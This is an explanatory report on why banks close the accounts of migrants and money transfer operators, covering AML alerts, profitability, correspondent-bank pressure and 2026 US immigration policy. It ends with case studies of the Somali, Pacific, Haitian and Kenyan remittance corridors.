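This obstacle is smaller for nationality because money transfer operators often record it at registration. An operator could take random samples of transfers from two nationalities, have analysts work out which were lawful, and count how many of the lawful ones its software had flagged. If each sample contained 1,000 lawful transfers, all from different customers, false positive rates of 2 and 6 percent would produce about 20 false alerts in one group and 60 in the other, a difference that chance alone would almost never produce.

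## How does an alert lead to a closed account, and what else closes accounts?

An alert leads to a closed account only if somebody at the bank decides that the customer is no longer worth keeping. Alerts influence that decision mainly by making the customer more expensive to keep. A bank can reach the same decision because the account earns too little, because it fears a fine, because a correspondent bank demands it, or because the government has issued a warning. The customer usually can't tell which reason applied.

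### From alert to closure

Suppose the hotel cleaner in Chicago opens a bank account with an ITIN and uses it to send money to Ghana. In March she collects $2,000 from members of her church for a funeral and sends it abroad the same day. The bank's software raises an alert, an analyst asks her about the money, and her answer settles the matter. In June the same rule flags a second collection, and she explains again. In September it flags a third, but she has moved house and the bank's letter never reaches her. The analyst now has $6,000 in pooled payments and an unanswered question, and files a suspicious activity report. (The American threshold for banks is $5,000, compared with $2,000 for money transfer operators.)

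The law doesn't require the bank to close her account after filing a report. Under guidance from 2000, if the activity continued, banks typically kept the customer and filed another report every 90 days, a practice that lasted more than 20 years, according to *Fincen is forcing banks to rethink some customer relationships*, an opinion article in American Banker. The article argues that newer FinCEN guidance has turned a report into a trigger for action, and predicts that ordinary retail customers will be the first to lose their accounts because they bring in little profit.

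This reading of the guidance is open to dispute. In its 2025 answers on suspicious activity reports, FinCEN told banks they need not conduct a separate review after each report to see whether the activity has continued, which should make it cheaper to keep a reported customer. The article also does not include a count of closures.

A bank has a reason to be more cautious about a customer after it files a report on her. If she later turns out to be a money mule, examiners will find that the bank suspected her and kept her anyway. A lawyer at Bracewell (2026) told the legal news service Law360 that "banks are always going to tilt toward conservative compliance" because hardly any customer is worth government scrutiny.

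The cleaner may then get a letter that gives no reason. American law forbids the bank to reveal that a suspicious activity report exists, but it allows the bank to explain why it is closing the account. In September 2026, FinCEN and four bank regulators set out the limits in the *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026). A bank may tell a customer that it is closing her account over suspected fraud or other suspicious activity. It may also discuss the dates, amounts and parties of the suspicious payments, even if a well-informed customer could guess that it had filed a report.

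So the bank could have told the cleaner that the three collections were the problem, and she could have brought a letter from her pastor. But the statement doesn't require the bank to tell her, and a bank that fears breaking the secrecy rule may say nothing.

Closure can also delay access to the money in the account. According to American Banker's *How big of a problem is debanking?*, many people who complained about a closure said they had no warning and often waited 30 to 60 days for their funds. For someone who sends money home every payday, that could mean missing two to four transfers.

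### What a small account is worth to a bank

A simple sum shows why a few false alerts can be enough. A bank that looks only at money keeps an account if:

yearly revenue > number of alerts × cost of each review + expected penalty

The expected penalty is the chance of a penalty multiplied by its size, so a one in 100,000 chance each year of a $1 million fine comes to $10 a year. If the cleaner's account earns the bank $60 a year, raises three alerts that cost $25 each to review, and has that $10 expected penalty, the bank loses $25 a year. All the figures are invented, and the table changes one or two of them at a time.

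| Case | Revenue | Reviews | Expected penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three alerts | $60 | $75 | $10 | −$25 |
| Three alerts, no risk of a penalty | $60 | $75 | $0 | −$15 |
| One alert | $60 | $25 | $10 | +$25 |
| Three alerts, reviews at $5 each | $60 | $15 | $10 | +$35 |
| Three alerts, a wealthier customer | $600 | $75 | $10 | +$515 |
| One alert, after an official warning | $60 | $25 | $60 | −$25 |

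In this example, the cost of reviews matters more than fines. The bank would lose money on the account even if regulators promised never to fine it, but it would keep the account if each review cost less than about $16.70. The wealthier customer triggers as many alerts as the cleaner but is in no danger of losing the account, so software that treated the two alike could still lead to unequal closures.

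The first and last rows both end in a loss of $25. The software caused the first loss by raising two more alerts, while a government warning caused the last by making the bank believe a penalty was six times as likely. Someone who saw only the closures could not tell which of the two had caused them.

Real banks don't do this calculation for each customer. They are more likely to apply a general rule, such as reviewing every account after a second report or dropping a type of customer that loses the bank money on average. Dropping a whole type of customer can close the account of someone who never triggered an alert.

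### Why banks drop money transfer operators

The chain is different for an operator. Its bank can't see individual senders, so it has to trust the operator's checks on thousands of people. If those checks fail, the bank could face a fine. It could also lose its own correspondent bank, and with it the ability to make international payments for all its other customers.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that an operator's account brings in $30,000 a year and costs $20,000 to monitor, and that keeping it creates a one in 1,000 chance each year of losing a correspondent relationship worth $50 million to the bank. That risk costs $50,000 a year on average, so the bank loses $40,000 a year by keeping the operator. Even if software cut the cost of monitoring to nothing, the bank would still lose $20,000 a year. Reducing false alerts might therefore save many migrants' accounts but hardly any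 operators' accounts, unless it also persuaded the correspondent that the operator was safe.

Large fines make such fears reasonable. In 2012 HSBC paid $1.9 billion after failing to stop two drug cartels from laundering more than $880 million (Bloomberg Businessweek, *The U.S.-Mexico border is becoming a banking desert*, 2018). John Byrne, then at a professional association for anti-money laundering specialists, told South Carolina Public Radio (2015) that banks feared even small mistakes in monitoring a risky customer could lead to fines or expensive reforms, and that closing the account was sometimes the better business decision.

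### The G20 survey of 2015

The most detailed survey of these closures is more than ten years old. The World Bank surveyed governments, banks and money transfer operators online between May and August 2015 at the G20's request. Its *Report on the G20 Survey on De-risking Activities in the Remittance Market* (2015) gives replies from 13 of 19 governments, 82 of 501 operators and only 25 of 3,000 banks. The World Bank acknowledges that the banks' answers are not statistically valid. The operators' answers are better but also unrepresentative, because firms that had lost their accounts had more reason to reply.

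Of the 82 operators, 24 reported at least one account closure in 2010, and 45 reported at least one in 2014. Part of the rise could reflect fading memories of 2010, but 38 operators had also received notice of upcoming closures. Twenty-three operators had no bank account for international remittances. Six of them could not operate normally, and the other 17 continued by sending money through other operators, transporting cash or using personal bank accounts, all of which make the money harder to monitor.

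Larger operators were more likely to lose an account in 2014. About 51 percent of small operators, 57 percent of medium ones and 60 percent of large ones lost at least one. The World Bank took this as evidence against the common belief that a good reputation and heavy spending on compliance persuade banks to keep an operator. However, a large operator has more accounts to lose, so it is more likely to lose at least one even if banks trust it more.

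The operators also reported the reasons their banks had given them, and the banks reported their own. The table shows how many respondents gave each of the five most common answers in either group.

| Reason for closing operators' accounts | Operators | Banks |
|---|---|---|
| Having operators as customers attracts supervisors' attention, even if they comply with the rules | 23 | – |
| Examiners indicated that the bank should stop serving all operators | 23 | – |
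| Risk to the bank's reputation | 22 | 3 |
| The risk outweighs the revenue | 20 | 4 |
| A correspondent bank pressed for closure | 15 | 4 |
| Inquiries from law enforcement | – | 3 |
| No confidence that operators vet their customers | – | 3 |

A dash means the answer was not among that group's top five. Neither group's top five included an actual breach of AML rules by an operator or alerts from the bank's software. Alerts could still have contributed to some of the answers, because a suspicious activity report can lead to a law enforcement inquiry. But most of the reasons concern operators as a class, and a bank could act on them without examining any payments.

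The examiners' role in account closures is disputed. Operators heard about it only from banks, which had an interest in blaming someone else for an unwelcome decision. But a bank might also hesitate to complain about its supervisor in a survey run for governments.

Of the 20 banks that still served operators, 13 earned less than 1 percent of their total revenue from this business. Penalties for serving operators were also rare. Only two of the 13 governments knew of a bank in their country that had faced enforcement action over its dealings with operators. Banks seem to have been reacting more to penalties they feared, or to the huge fines for other failures, than to any they had received for serving remittance firms.

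### Later surveys

Between April and November 2017, World Bank staff visited eight countries that depend on foreign banks for their international payments: Bangladesh, Guatemala, Jamaica, Mexico, the Philippines, Samoa, South Africa and Tonga. Their report, *The Decline in Access to Correspondent Banking Services in Emerging Markets* (2018), doesn't name the country in each case, because the authorities spoke in confidence.

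In almost all eight, correspondent banks had told some local banks to stop serving money transfer operators. This is direct evidence for the second chain and shows that a bank in Jamaica or Samoa may drop an operator it has no complaint about.

Global banks cut off some local banks while training others in the same country, so nationality alone can't explain their choices. Some closures were justified. In one country, every foreign correspondent bank cut ties with a prominent bank that had dismissed its top managers for money laundering and corruption.

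All the bankers interviewed said that correspondent accounts had become much more expensive to maintain and needed more transactions or higher fees to cover their costs. One bank's cost per transaction rose from $9 to between $50 and $60 after it had to switch correspondents. At that price, sending a single $200 remittance is not worthwhile, and even bulk settlement becomes hard for an operator with little business.

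The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors risks to the financial system, surveyed more than 300 banks in nearly 50 jurisdictions for a 2017 report. The World Bank cites its finding that correspondent relationships were declining in every region, most of all for payments in dollars and euros. In a 2018 review of remittance firms' access to banking, the Board said banks refused these firms because of low profits, the sector's perceived risk, and, in some countries, weak supervision and poor compliance by the firms. The last two reasons help balance the G20 survey, in which operators rated their own sector highly.

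The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) studied banks near the Mexican border, where cash and cross-border payments are common. According to the credit union association CUNA, GAO surveyed 406 institutions nationwide, 115 of which operated in the border region. GAO estimated that 80 percent of border banks, plus or minus 11 percentage points, had closed accounts because of money laundering risk. The same share had limited or refused accounts for customer types they considered high-risk.

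These percentages are shares of banks, not customers, so a bank that closed one account for this reason counts the same as a bank that closed thousands. Bloomberg Businessweek reports GAO's finding that one major bank closed 5,000 accounts in 2016, less than 0.5 percent of its total. Nearly every bank in a region can therefore close accounts over money laundering risk while the great majority of customers keep theirs.

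GAO also provides the best available hint about how alerts contribute to closures. In 2016, bank branches in the border region filed on average two and a half times as many suspicious activity reports as branches in other high-risk counties. More reports mean more reviews, which make small accounts less profitable. But more drug money in the region could explain both the reports and the closures, and the survey can't distinguish that explanation from excessive suspicion by banks.

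A GAO director told Congress that American money transmitters serving Haiti, Liberia, Nepal and Somalia had reported losing bank accounts because of the extra monitoring their business requires (summarised in regreport.info's *GAO recaps ‘de-risking’ findings in hearing, again suggests review of BSA/AML rules*, 2018). All four countries are poor and fragile, so the case for careful checks is stronger there than elsewhere, and losing remittances does more harm.

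No one appears to have asked banks and operators the same questions on this scale since, so the ranking of reasons dates from before most banks used machine learning to monitor payments.

### What happens when FATF grey-lists a country

Grey-listing provides a different kind of test because it changes a whole country's official risk on a known date. FATF's grey list names countries that are under increased monitoring and have promised to fix weaknesses in their AML controls. FATF asks banks to apply extra checks to the few countries on its black list, but not to those on the grey list. Many banks still use the grey list in their risk scores, so a listing can raise the score of every customer who sends money to that country, even though the customers' behaviour hasn't changed.

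*The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramäki, 2016) compared payments between banks before and after countries were added to the list. Listed countries received up to 10 percent fewer payments from abroad, while the number they sent did not change. Remittances to these countries are among the incoming payments, but an operator's bulk settlement appears in such data as one payment even if it covers a thousand families, so remittances may not have fallen by the same percentage.

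*The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, a later International Monetary Fund study by Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold (2021), found a larger effect on a broader measure. It estimated that capital inflows to emerging and developing countries, including foreign investment and bank lending, fell by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP after a listing. Investors may have been reacting to the same bad governance that led FATF to list the country.

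Links between banks follow a similar pattern. Tara Rice, Goetz von Peter and Codruta Boar (2020), in *On the Global Retreat of Correspondent Banks*, found that the number of active correspondents fell by about a fifth between 2011 and 2018, and that banks withdrew more from countries with poor governance and weak controls on illicit finance. At the country level, that looks like a sensible response to risk. None of the three studies can show how many of the lost payments were lawful, or whether software, a bank's managers or the senders stopped them.

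### The United States in 2026

Recent events in the United States have brought several possible causes together in just over a year:

| Date | Event | Likely effect on closures |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Executive order on "fair banking" | Fewer, where customers' views are the reason |
| November 2025 | FinCEN alert on sending abroad wages from unlawful work | More |
| May 19, 2026 | Executive order on customers without legal status | More |
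| June 5, 2026 | Advisory with red flags for unauthorised work | More |
| June 12, 2026 | Guidance on sharing customer data between banks | More |
| October 2026 | Action against the nine largest national banks over "debanking" | Fewer |

The May order, the White House's *Restoring Integrity to America's Financial System*, states that "low-dollar cross-border funds transfers" have been used for terrorist financing, drug trafficking and human trafficking, but gives no estimate of how often. It told the Treasury to issue the June advisory and to propose stronger rules on customer checks within 90 days. The rules were to let banks ask about immigration status and work permits when relevant to fraud or other illicit finance. Regulators also had 180 days to consider whether consular identity cards, such as Mexico's, are too risky.

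The order did not require banks to collect citizenship information or close any account. According to ABC News' *Treasury expands bank data-sharing rules tied to Trump immigration crackdown* (2026), banks had lobbied for months against such a requirement. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told bankers that the advisory "does not ask banks to become immigration officers".

Others think pressure was the purpose. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, compares the advisory to Operation Choke Point, in which regulators pressed banks in the 2010s to drop payday lenders and other lawful businesses. A lawyer at the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2026) accuses the government of using banks to limit immigrants' work and wealth. The conservative Washington Examiner's *Trump Treasury pushes banks to stop doing business with illegal immigrants* (2026) also describes a campaign to restrict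 access to banks in order to get people to leave the country. The pressure is hard to doubt because both opponents and sympathisers describe it, but these accounts don't measure how banks responded.

The order also argues that lending to borrowers who face deportation is riskier, because they may lose their wages and stop repaying. That could justify refusing a mortgage, but not closing an account that has no overdraft or loan.

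The data-sharing guidance could matter more in the long run. Under section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act, banks may share information about suspected money laundering or terrorist financing, and customers cannot sue them for it. *Beyond AML*, by the law firm Sidley, explains that the new guidance makes clear that this protection also covers suspected fraud. Banks may exchange alerts from transaction monitoring and decisions to close accounts in real time, even if the receiving bank has no connection to the customer. They still may not share suspicious activity reports this way, and participation is voluntary.

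Sharing information between banks helps to catch criminals who spread their transactions across several of them, but it can also spread one bank's mistake to others. If the cleaner's bank closes her account over the funeral collections and shares the decision, a second bank may treat that closure as independent evidence against her and close her account too. A third bank may then see two closures, even though both rest on the same unanswered letter.

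It is unclear how far this applies to migrants in particular. ABC News reported that banks could now share information because of signs tied to immigration status, such as a customer's use of an ITIN. The U.S. Treasury's statement mentions only fraud and other crimes, and its examples are technical, such as logins from distant places and several accounts with the same identifying details. But the June advisory had linked ITINs to payroll fraud a week earlier, so a bank could treat ITIN use as a sign of fraud and share information on that basis.

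### Did 20,000 people lose their accounts?

Berry (2026), in *As banks close accounts, experts point to immigration crackdown*, reported on June 24 that more than 20,000 consumers had abruptly lost their bank accounts "in recent months", and that experts blamed immigration policy. The accompanying chart shows complaints about debanking to the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), so the 20,000 is most likely a count of complaints. It is not a reliable measure of how many accounts banks closed, and even less so of how many they closed because of immigration policy.

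The true number of closures could be much higher, because most people who lose an account never complain to a federal agency. Some complaints could also come from people whose banks had good reason to close their accounts, or from one person writing several times. The CFPB's data do not identify complainants, according to Insurance Journal's *Just 35 Complaints of Debanking Cite Political Bias Despite Trump Order* (2025), so there is no count of migrants among them.

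Older counts vary widely depending on the definition used. The Senate Banking Committee found 8,056 complaints of improper account closure over three years, or about 2,700 a year. American Banker put the yearly number in the hundreds. In the data that Insurance Journal describes, only 35 complaints cited political or religious bias, and none included proof of it. If the counts used the same categories, 20,000 in a few months would be a very large increase over any of them.

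Complaints of all kinds to the CFPB rose from about 3.2 million in 2024 to 6.6 million in 2025 (CFPB, 2026). The agency blamed abuse by credit repair firms and social media influencers, according to *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse* (Berry, 2026). Those firms mostly dispute entries in credit reports, so they may have had little effect on complaints about closed accounts. Publicity could have had more effect, because after a year of news about debanking, a person who loses an account is more likely to know that she can complain.

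The dates also make some explanations less likely. If the closures took place over the months before June 24, the advisory of June 5 and the guidance of June 12 came too late to cause most of them. Even the May order was only five weeks old by June 24. The FinCEN alert of November 2025 came early enough to be a cause, and banks that were lobbying against the order knew it was coming and could have closed accounts in advance. Ordinary closures over fraud, alerts and low profits would have continued throughout.

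Banks disclose little about how they decide to close accounts. The Nation's *Why Is Bank of America Asking Clients About Their Citizenship?* reports that, after customers described being asked about their citizenship, Bank of America said it had requested this information for nearly a decade and did not consider it when setting up accounts. This does not establish whether a bank uses an ITIN or a foreign destination to decide which accounts to close. New Lines Magazine's *How De-Banking Became a Conservative Rallying Cry* reports that many closures seem to follow a transfer to or from certain countries. An automated rule, a sanctions policy or a cautious manager could explain that pattern equally well.

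Since then, pressure against closing accounts has grown. Compliance Week's *CFPB targets debanking practices after OCC report* (2026) describes CFPB action against the nine largest national banks, after their supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), found that they had maintained debanking policies. FinCEN notes that new rules also forbid three bank regulators from pushing for closures because of a customer's political, social, cultural or religious views, or solely because the customer's business is lawful but politically disfavoured. The business provision might help a remittance operator, but neither provision mentions immigration status, so they do little for a cleaner with an ITIN.

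### How much can be blamed on software?

Alerts probably play little part in the closure of remittance operators' accounts. Banks closed these accounts mainly because the business earned little and seemed to risk a fine or the loss of a correspondent relationship. These reasons recur in the G20 survey, the country studies and GAO's work, although each source has its own weaknesses. Screening software contributes to closures mostly because it can't show an operator's bank who the senders are.

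Software may well play a larger part in closures of migrants' own accounts, because alerts create review costs and reports that make a small account unattractive to a bank. But no source gives the share of closures that began with an alert. Low profit strengthens every other reason to close an account, and may explain why a bank closes one it could have kept by making one more phone call. Fines influence closures more because banks fear them than because they are frequent. There is good evidence of political pressure on American banks in 2026, but only weak evidence of how many accounts were closed because of it.

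Banks could tell these causes apart using records they already hold. For each closed account, they would need the date, the yearly revenue, the number of alerts and reports, the destinations of payments, the type of identification number, and any instruction from a correspondent bank or change of policy that led to the decision. They would need the same details for accounts they kept open.

A bank could measure the effect of an alert on account closures by comparing customers just below and just above its alert threshold. If software raises an alert at a risk score of 60, customers who score 59 and 60 are nearly the same apart from the alert. Suppose the bank later closes 5 of every 1,000 accounts that scored 59 and 15 of every 1,000 that scored 60. The alert would then have caused about 10 closures per 1,000 accounts.

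The effect of policy would show in closures of accounts with no alerts. Suppose these rise from 4 to 12 per 1,000 among ITIN holders after the May order, but only from 4 to 5 per 1,000 among other customers with similar revenue. Software, profit or a general tightening would be unlikely to explain the extra 7 closures per 1,000.

Researchers outside the banks can't make either comparison, and they are losing some of the evidence they had. In August 2026 the CFPB decided to stop publishing the written accounts in consumers' complaints, according to ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB ends publication of consumer complaint narratives* (2026). The agency argued that these unverified accounts were of little use and often misleading. However, they were the only public part of the data where a customer could mention, for example, that her bank account closed a week after she sent money to Ghana.

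## What happened in corridors that lost banking services?

Remittances rarely stop when banks drop the operators in a corridor. In the best-documented cases, some operators closed, others found a new bank or carried cash, and most of the money seems to have kept arriving. The best available estimate, from Somali operators' records, is that de-risking reduced transfers by about 8 percent. Much less is known about what families lost through higher prices and delays, or how much of that 8 percent reached them by another route.

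### Britain to Somalia

Barclays reviewed its dealings with money service businesses in late 2012 and early 2013 and decided to cut back, particularly on firms that sent money to Somalia, according to a legal note on Mondaq (2014). On May 8, 2013, it wrote to Dahabshiil, the largest Somali operator, and to others that it would close their accounts that summer. Barclays explained in the letter, quoted in Hiiraan Online's *Why Barclays wants to cut Somalia's money transfer lifeline*, that it had changed its "acceptance and eligibility criteria" for the sector. This reason applied to a class of customers and didn't depend on anything Dahabshiil had done.

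Barclays was more open when it answered a public petition. According to FinTech Futures' *Barclays loses High Court battle on remittance closures*, the bank said it feared that it might unwittingly carry criminal money and that regulators could fine it, as they had fined other global banks. Barclays also cited a report by its regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which suggested that some money service businesses had been complicit in financing terrorism.

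Somali families had few alternatives. Somalia had no formal banking sector, and the New Statesman (2013) noted that Western Union and its main rivals did not operate there. Oxfam warned that the closures would also affect people outside Britain, because many operators elsewhere in Europe routed their Somali transfers through the UK.

The amount of money at stake is uncertain. Oxfam put the flow from Britain to Somalia at more than £100 million a year and the New Statesman put it at around £500 million, although both gave about $1.3 billion as the total from all countries. At the exchange rate of the time, £500 million was about $800 million, or some 60 percent of that total, which seems too high. Hiiraan Online gives $500 million, so the New Statesman's figure may be in dollars and printed with a pound sign by mistake.

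Sources also differ on how many firms were affected. Lochery (2014), in *Destroying What Works?*, counts 250 money service businesses, including four major Somali operators. Lowery and Ramachandran (2015), in *Unintended Consequences of Anti–Money Laundering Policies for Poor Countries*, count more than 140 remittance companies, perhaps because they use a narrower category. After protests, Barclays extended the deadline for some firms, but by mid-October only one Somali operator still had its account.

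Dahabshiil sued Barclays for allegedly abusing a dominant market position. Brick Court Chambers' *International money remitter wins interim injunction against Barclays* (2013) reports that the High Court ordered the bank on November 5, 2013, to keep serving Dahabshiil until a trial. The judge found issues to try but did not rule that Barclays had broken the law. According to the Africa Research Institute, the court scheduled the trial for October 2014 and Barclays won the right to appeal the order. Garowe Online's *Somalis panic as cash flow dries up after U.S. remittance lifeline cut* reports that Barclays still closed Dahabshiil's accounts in 2014.

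Dahabshiil was still sending money from several Western countries in 2023, but operators in Britain continued to lose accounts. The Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime's *Stricter measures targeting remittance companies* describes a later wave of closures that sped up after the FCA sent a letter in July, apparently in 2020. Even consultants whose business was introducing operators to willing banks were running out of banks to try. Only one British broker openly offered the insurance that protects customers' money if an operator fails, and it was reluctant to cover firms serving Somalia.

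The effects of this second wave are hard to measure because business had already fallen. The Mail & Guardian reported that lockdowns had closed many agents' premises and that customers were reluctant to go out with cash. It also reported that researchers were about to publish a study of how the remittance system supports the arms trade between Yemen and Somalia. Banks therefore had some basis for concern about this corridor, although arms dealers' use of the system is little evidence about the payments of ordinary customers, such as a nurse in London.

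### Somali operators in the United States and Australia

In early 2015, Merchants Bank in the United States also closed the accounts of Somali remittance operators. Westpac, the only bank in Australia still working with such operators, planned to close their accounts at the end of March. An Australian court later found that Westpac's monitoring was weak, so the bank had some reason to avoid business it couldn't check.

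Garowe Online reported that traders felt the American closures first, because they were trying to send thousands of dollars at a time. This can affect families too. According to the Rift Valley Institute's *Challenges for the Somali money transfer sector*, operators abroad send their deposits in bulk to a clearing house, usually in the United Arab Emirates. The clearing house pays Somali traders, who buy imports with the money and then replenish the funds of the operator's agents in Somalia. If the traders receive less abroad, the agents may run short of cash for families waiting for $200.

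### The Pacific islands

KlickEx, a digital money transfer company that served the Pacific, lost all 37 of its bank accounts over about a year and a half, around 2016. Euromoney's *Africa* reports that the banks had come to see it as a money laundering risk, although it had no known history of trouble with launderers. KlickEx had opened about 20 of the accounts with HSBC for an expansion into Africa, which it then had to postpone.

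In the Pacific, the company kept operating by flying or shipping millions of dollars in cash every day, which was expensive and dangerous. It couldn't count on finding another bank because correspondent banks were telling local banks in several countries to drop money transfer operators.

Euromoney gives no prices or volumes from before and after the closures, so the case doesn't show whether families in the islands received less. It is good evidence, however, that a licensed digital firm had to go back to moving banknotes.

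### Haiti

Citi, one of the few global banks in Haiti, decided to close its operations there after more than 50 years. It cited weak demand from institutional clients, and it kept its correspondent services for existing clients, according to HaitiLibre's *Citi (Citibank) will cease its operations in Haiti*. A bank can therefore close its offices in a country without ending the correspondent services that remittances pass through.

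The refusals reported in 2026 are more worrying but harder to explain. Carroll (2026) writes in *Remittances to Haiti* that, in a week around the start of September, Western Union refused transfers from his medical charity, Haitian Hearts, to patients in Haiti. The charity had sent such payments for years. Four of the patients were women with congestive heart failure who needed the money each month for medication, and Carroll feared they could die without it. He does not know why the transfers failed. The charity was trying other services.

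Screening is a plausible cause, because one organisation paying many unrelated people in Haiti resembles several red flags. Missing a suspicious payment became more serious in 2025, after the United States designated some Haitian gangs as terrorist groups. HaitiLibre's *Increased surveillance of financial transactions in the Haitian banking system* (2025) reports that banks in Haiti then came under tighter surveillance rules. But Carroll also writes that patients went to Western Union branches and were not given their cash, which could have been caused by a problem at the branch itself.

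People in Haiti commonly have trouble collecting remittances for reasons unrelated to software. The UN's *Interim report of the Panel of Experts on Haiti* (2026) found that gangs had tightened their control over remittance houses. AyiboPost describes a man in the town of Dame-Marie who came to collect $100 for his blind mother and was pressed to buy rice and soap before he could have the money.

American policy is another possible influence. A 1 percent tax on remittances took effect on January 1, 2026, and on March 2 the Department of Homeland Security announced that it would work to end all remittances to Haiti, according to Documented's *For Haitian Immigrants, a Proposed Remittances Ban Sparks Fear of Deadly Consequences*. The case of Cuba shows that government restrictions can disrupt remittances without banks withdrawing. Western Union stopped serving the island after new American limits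 in 2019. It resumed transfers from the United States in May 2024, but capped them at $2,000 and paid only into accounts at selected Cuban banks, according to Sikder (2024), in *Western Union Resumes Money Transfer Service to Cuba from the US*.

### Did global firms block transfers to Kenya?

In August 2026 a Ghanaian website carried a story headlined *Global firms block Kenya cash transfers in dirty money fears*. It reported that Sendwave and Wise had stopped transfers for most Kenyan users. The original appears to be a report of August 18 in Kenya's Business Daily, which bne IntelliNews' *Sendwave, Wise restrict Kenya transfers amid heightened AML scrutiny* (2026) summarised the next day. The details are less dramatic than the headline:

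| Firm | What it did | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| Sendwave | Told a customer it couldn't provide wallet services | "Technical difficulties" |
| Wise | Told at least one customer that the account could no longer send or receive money and would close in October | None |
| Hurupay | Withdrew its dollar services from Kenya in July | Not reported |
| PayPal | Froze or restricted an unspecified number of accounts | Customers hadn't supplied information about their work and residence |
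| Chipper Cash | Some transfers failed; no confirmed suspension | None |

The press linked the firms' departures to money laundering risk, which is a reasonable guess, but none of the firms confirmed it. Kenya has been on FATF's grey list since February 2024, and in July a court heard that people had used Sendwave, among other platforms, to move money in a suspected $2.3 million laundering scheme. Nobody accused Sendwave of wrongdoing, and it still listed Kenya among its markets.

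The people affected were mostly Kenyans with their own accounts, such as freelancers paid from abroad. These reports don't establish that migrants sending money to relatives' mobile wallets lost service. The distinction is not always clear, since Hurupay's users also received money from friends and family, according to Mwanaspoti's *US crypto firm exits Kenya amid anti-money laundering scrutiny*. At PayPal, the problem was that many users couldn't supply the identity documents the company required, Busuru reports in *Kenyan freelancers and small businesses locked out of earnings*.

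Firms also leave Kenya for commercial reasons. WeeTracker's *Money Transfer Provider Bonto Exits Kenya As CBK Formally Revokes Its Licence* (2025) reports that Bonto, a licensed remittance provider, closed in 2025 because of difficult market conditions. In other cases, the government has closed firms. MyJoyOnline's *Kenya shuts Somali-linked money transfer firms* reports that Kenya shut down Somali-linked operators after the militant group al-Shabab attacked a university in Garissa.

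### An estimate from operators' own records

In 2015, a working group at the Center for Global Development, a think tank, reviewed the evidence. Lowery and Ramachandran led the group, which included researchers, former Treasury officials, and people from Western Union and WorldRemit, which had a stake in the outcome. The group found "extensive suggestive evidence" of harm but said the data were "too weak to make systemic judgments". It recommended a rigorous study of causes.

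The closest thing to such a study is a University of Glasgow doctoral thesis, *Essays on remittances in conflict-affected and fragile states* (Mohamed, 2025). Mohamed obtained transaction records from three Somali operators, Amal Express, Dahabshiil and Taaj, covering migrants in Australia, Canada, Norway, Sweden and the United States from January 2017 to May 2023. These countries had economic shocks at different times, including de-risking measures against Somali operators in Norway and Canada.

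He used a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = (after − before, where the shock occurred) − (after − before, elsewhere)

Suppose that senders in Norway average $250 a month before banks close operators' accounts and $240 afterwards, while senders in other countries go from $250 to $260. The fall in Norway is only $10, but without the closures its senders might have increased their transfers by $10 like everyone else. The estimated effect is therefore −$20, or 8 percent. (The dollar amounts are invented, but 8 percent is Mohamed's estimate for de-risking.)

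The table compares it with his other main results. The last row comes from a separate analysis of transfers from eight countries to districts of Somalia between 2017 and 2021.

| Event | Change in amount sent | Change in number of transfers |
|---|---|---|
| De-risking measures | −8% | – |
| Sender's currency loses 5 to 10 percent against the dollar | −4% | −3% |
| Sharp rise in food and electricity prices where the sender lives | −29% | −19% |
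| One more violent incident in the recipient's district the month before | −1.3% | −0.9% |

Losing banking services therefore did more damage than a moderate fall in the currency, but much less than a jump in migrants' living costs. The estimate for violence in the last row is less certain than it looks, because it rose from 1.3 percent to about 10 percent when Mohamed used the deployment of African Union troops to help separate cause from effect.

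The 8 percent estimate may reflect more than account closures. War and drought in Somalia should affect senders everywhere, so the comparison removes much of their influence. Exchange rates are a bigger problem because they differ between sending countries. In Norway, the price of a dollar rose by 21 percent between January 2022 and May 2023, which made it more expensive to send the same dollar amount. Mohamed estimated currency and price shocks separately, but because de-risking occurred in only two countries, it is hard to rule out other local changes, such as a change in how many Somalis had work.

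The records also cover only three operators, which can distort the estimate. A sender who left Dahabshiil for an operator outside the study would count as a loss, even though the family still got its money. If a small rival lost its bank account and its customers moved to Dahabshiil, the data would show a gain and hide part of the harm. Because all three operators stayed in business, the estimate can't show what happens when the last operator in a corridor closes.

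### Prices and competition

The working group reported that after the closures in Britain, the United States and Australia, only larger operators still had bank accounts. Industry bodies told it that many smaller firms had closed or become agents of larger ones. Dominic Thorncroft, who chaired a British association of payment firms, told Euromoney that only a handful of international brands could still trade, and that African routes were the worst affected. He represented firms that were losing business, but the World Bank's 2015 survey also found operators without accounts.

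Fewer competitors should mean higher prices. *Immigrants pony up more cash for wire transfers* (Lorenzetti, 2014) reported that American banks were giving up international transfers because of compliance costs, and that low-income immigrants were paying more as a result, after years of falling prices. Because this was a news report about the banks' own transfer services, it is weak evidence of what happens when banks stop serving independent operators.

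Published prices for Somalia don't establish whether account closures made remittances more expensive. In World Bank data that Mohamed cites, sending money from Australia cost 13 percent of the amount sent at the end of 2020 and 5 percent in the third quarter of 2023. In that quarter it cost 5.3 percent from the United States, where senders already have dollars and don't pay to exchange currency. Banks had closed Somali operators' accounts in both countries. The closures may have kept prices higher than they would otherwise have been, but the fall of 8 percentage points in Australia shows that other factors can matter more.

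Average prices can also be misleading when firms leave, because the average can change even if no remaining firm changes its price. Suppose four operators charge 5, 6, 7 and 10 percent, for an average of 7. If the most expensive one loses its bank account, the average drops to 6. If the cheapest loses its account, the average rises to about 7.7. To measure the effect of a closure, a researcher would need to follow the same firms over time and know where the closed firm's customers went.

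### Effects on households

No study appears to have followed families through a closure and recorded what they spent. The closest evidence is Mohamed's thesis, which compares Somali households that receive remittances with similar households that don't. Recipients spent more on food and other goods, saved more and kept their children in school longer. The benefits were largest for households that weren't poor.

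This comparison doesn't measure the harm from losing a bank account. Families with relatives abroad may differ in ways the survey didn't record, and most families affected by a closure lose only part of their income from abroad, or get it late. Suppose 100 families each receive $200 a month and the total falls by 8 percent. Each family might get $16 less, or 92 might get the full amount and eight might get nothing. The average loss is the same, but the second outcome is far worse and closer to what Carroll's patients faced.

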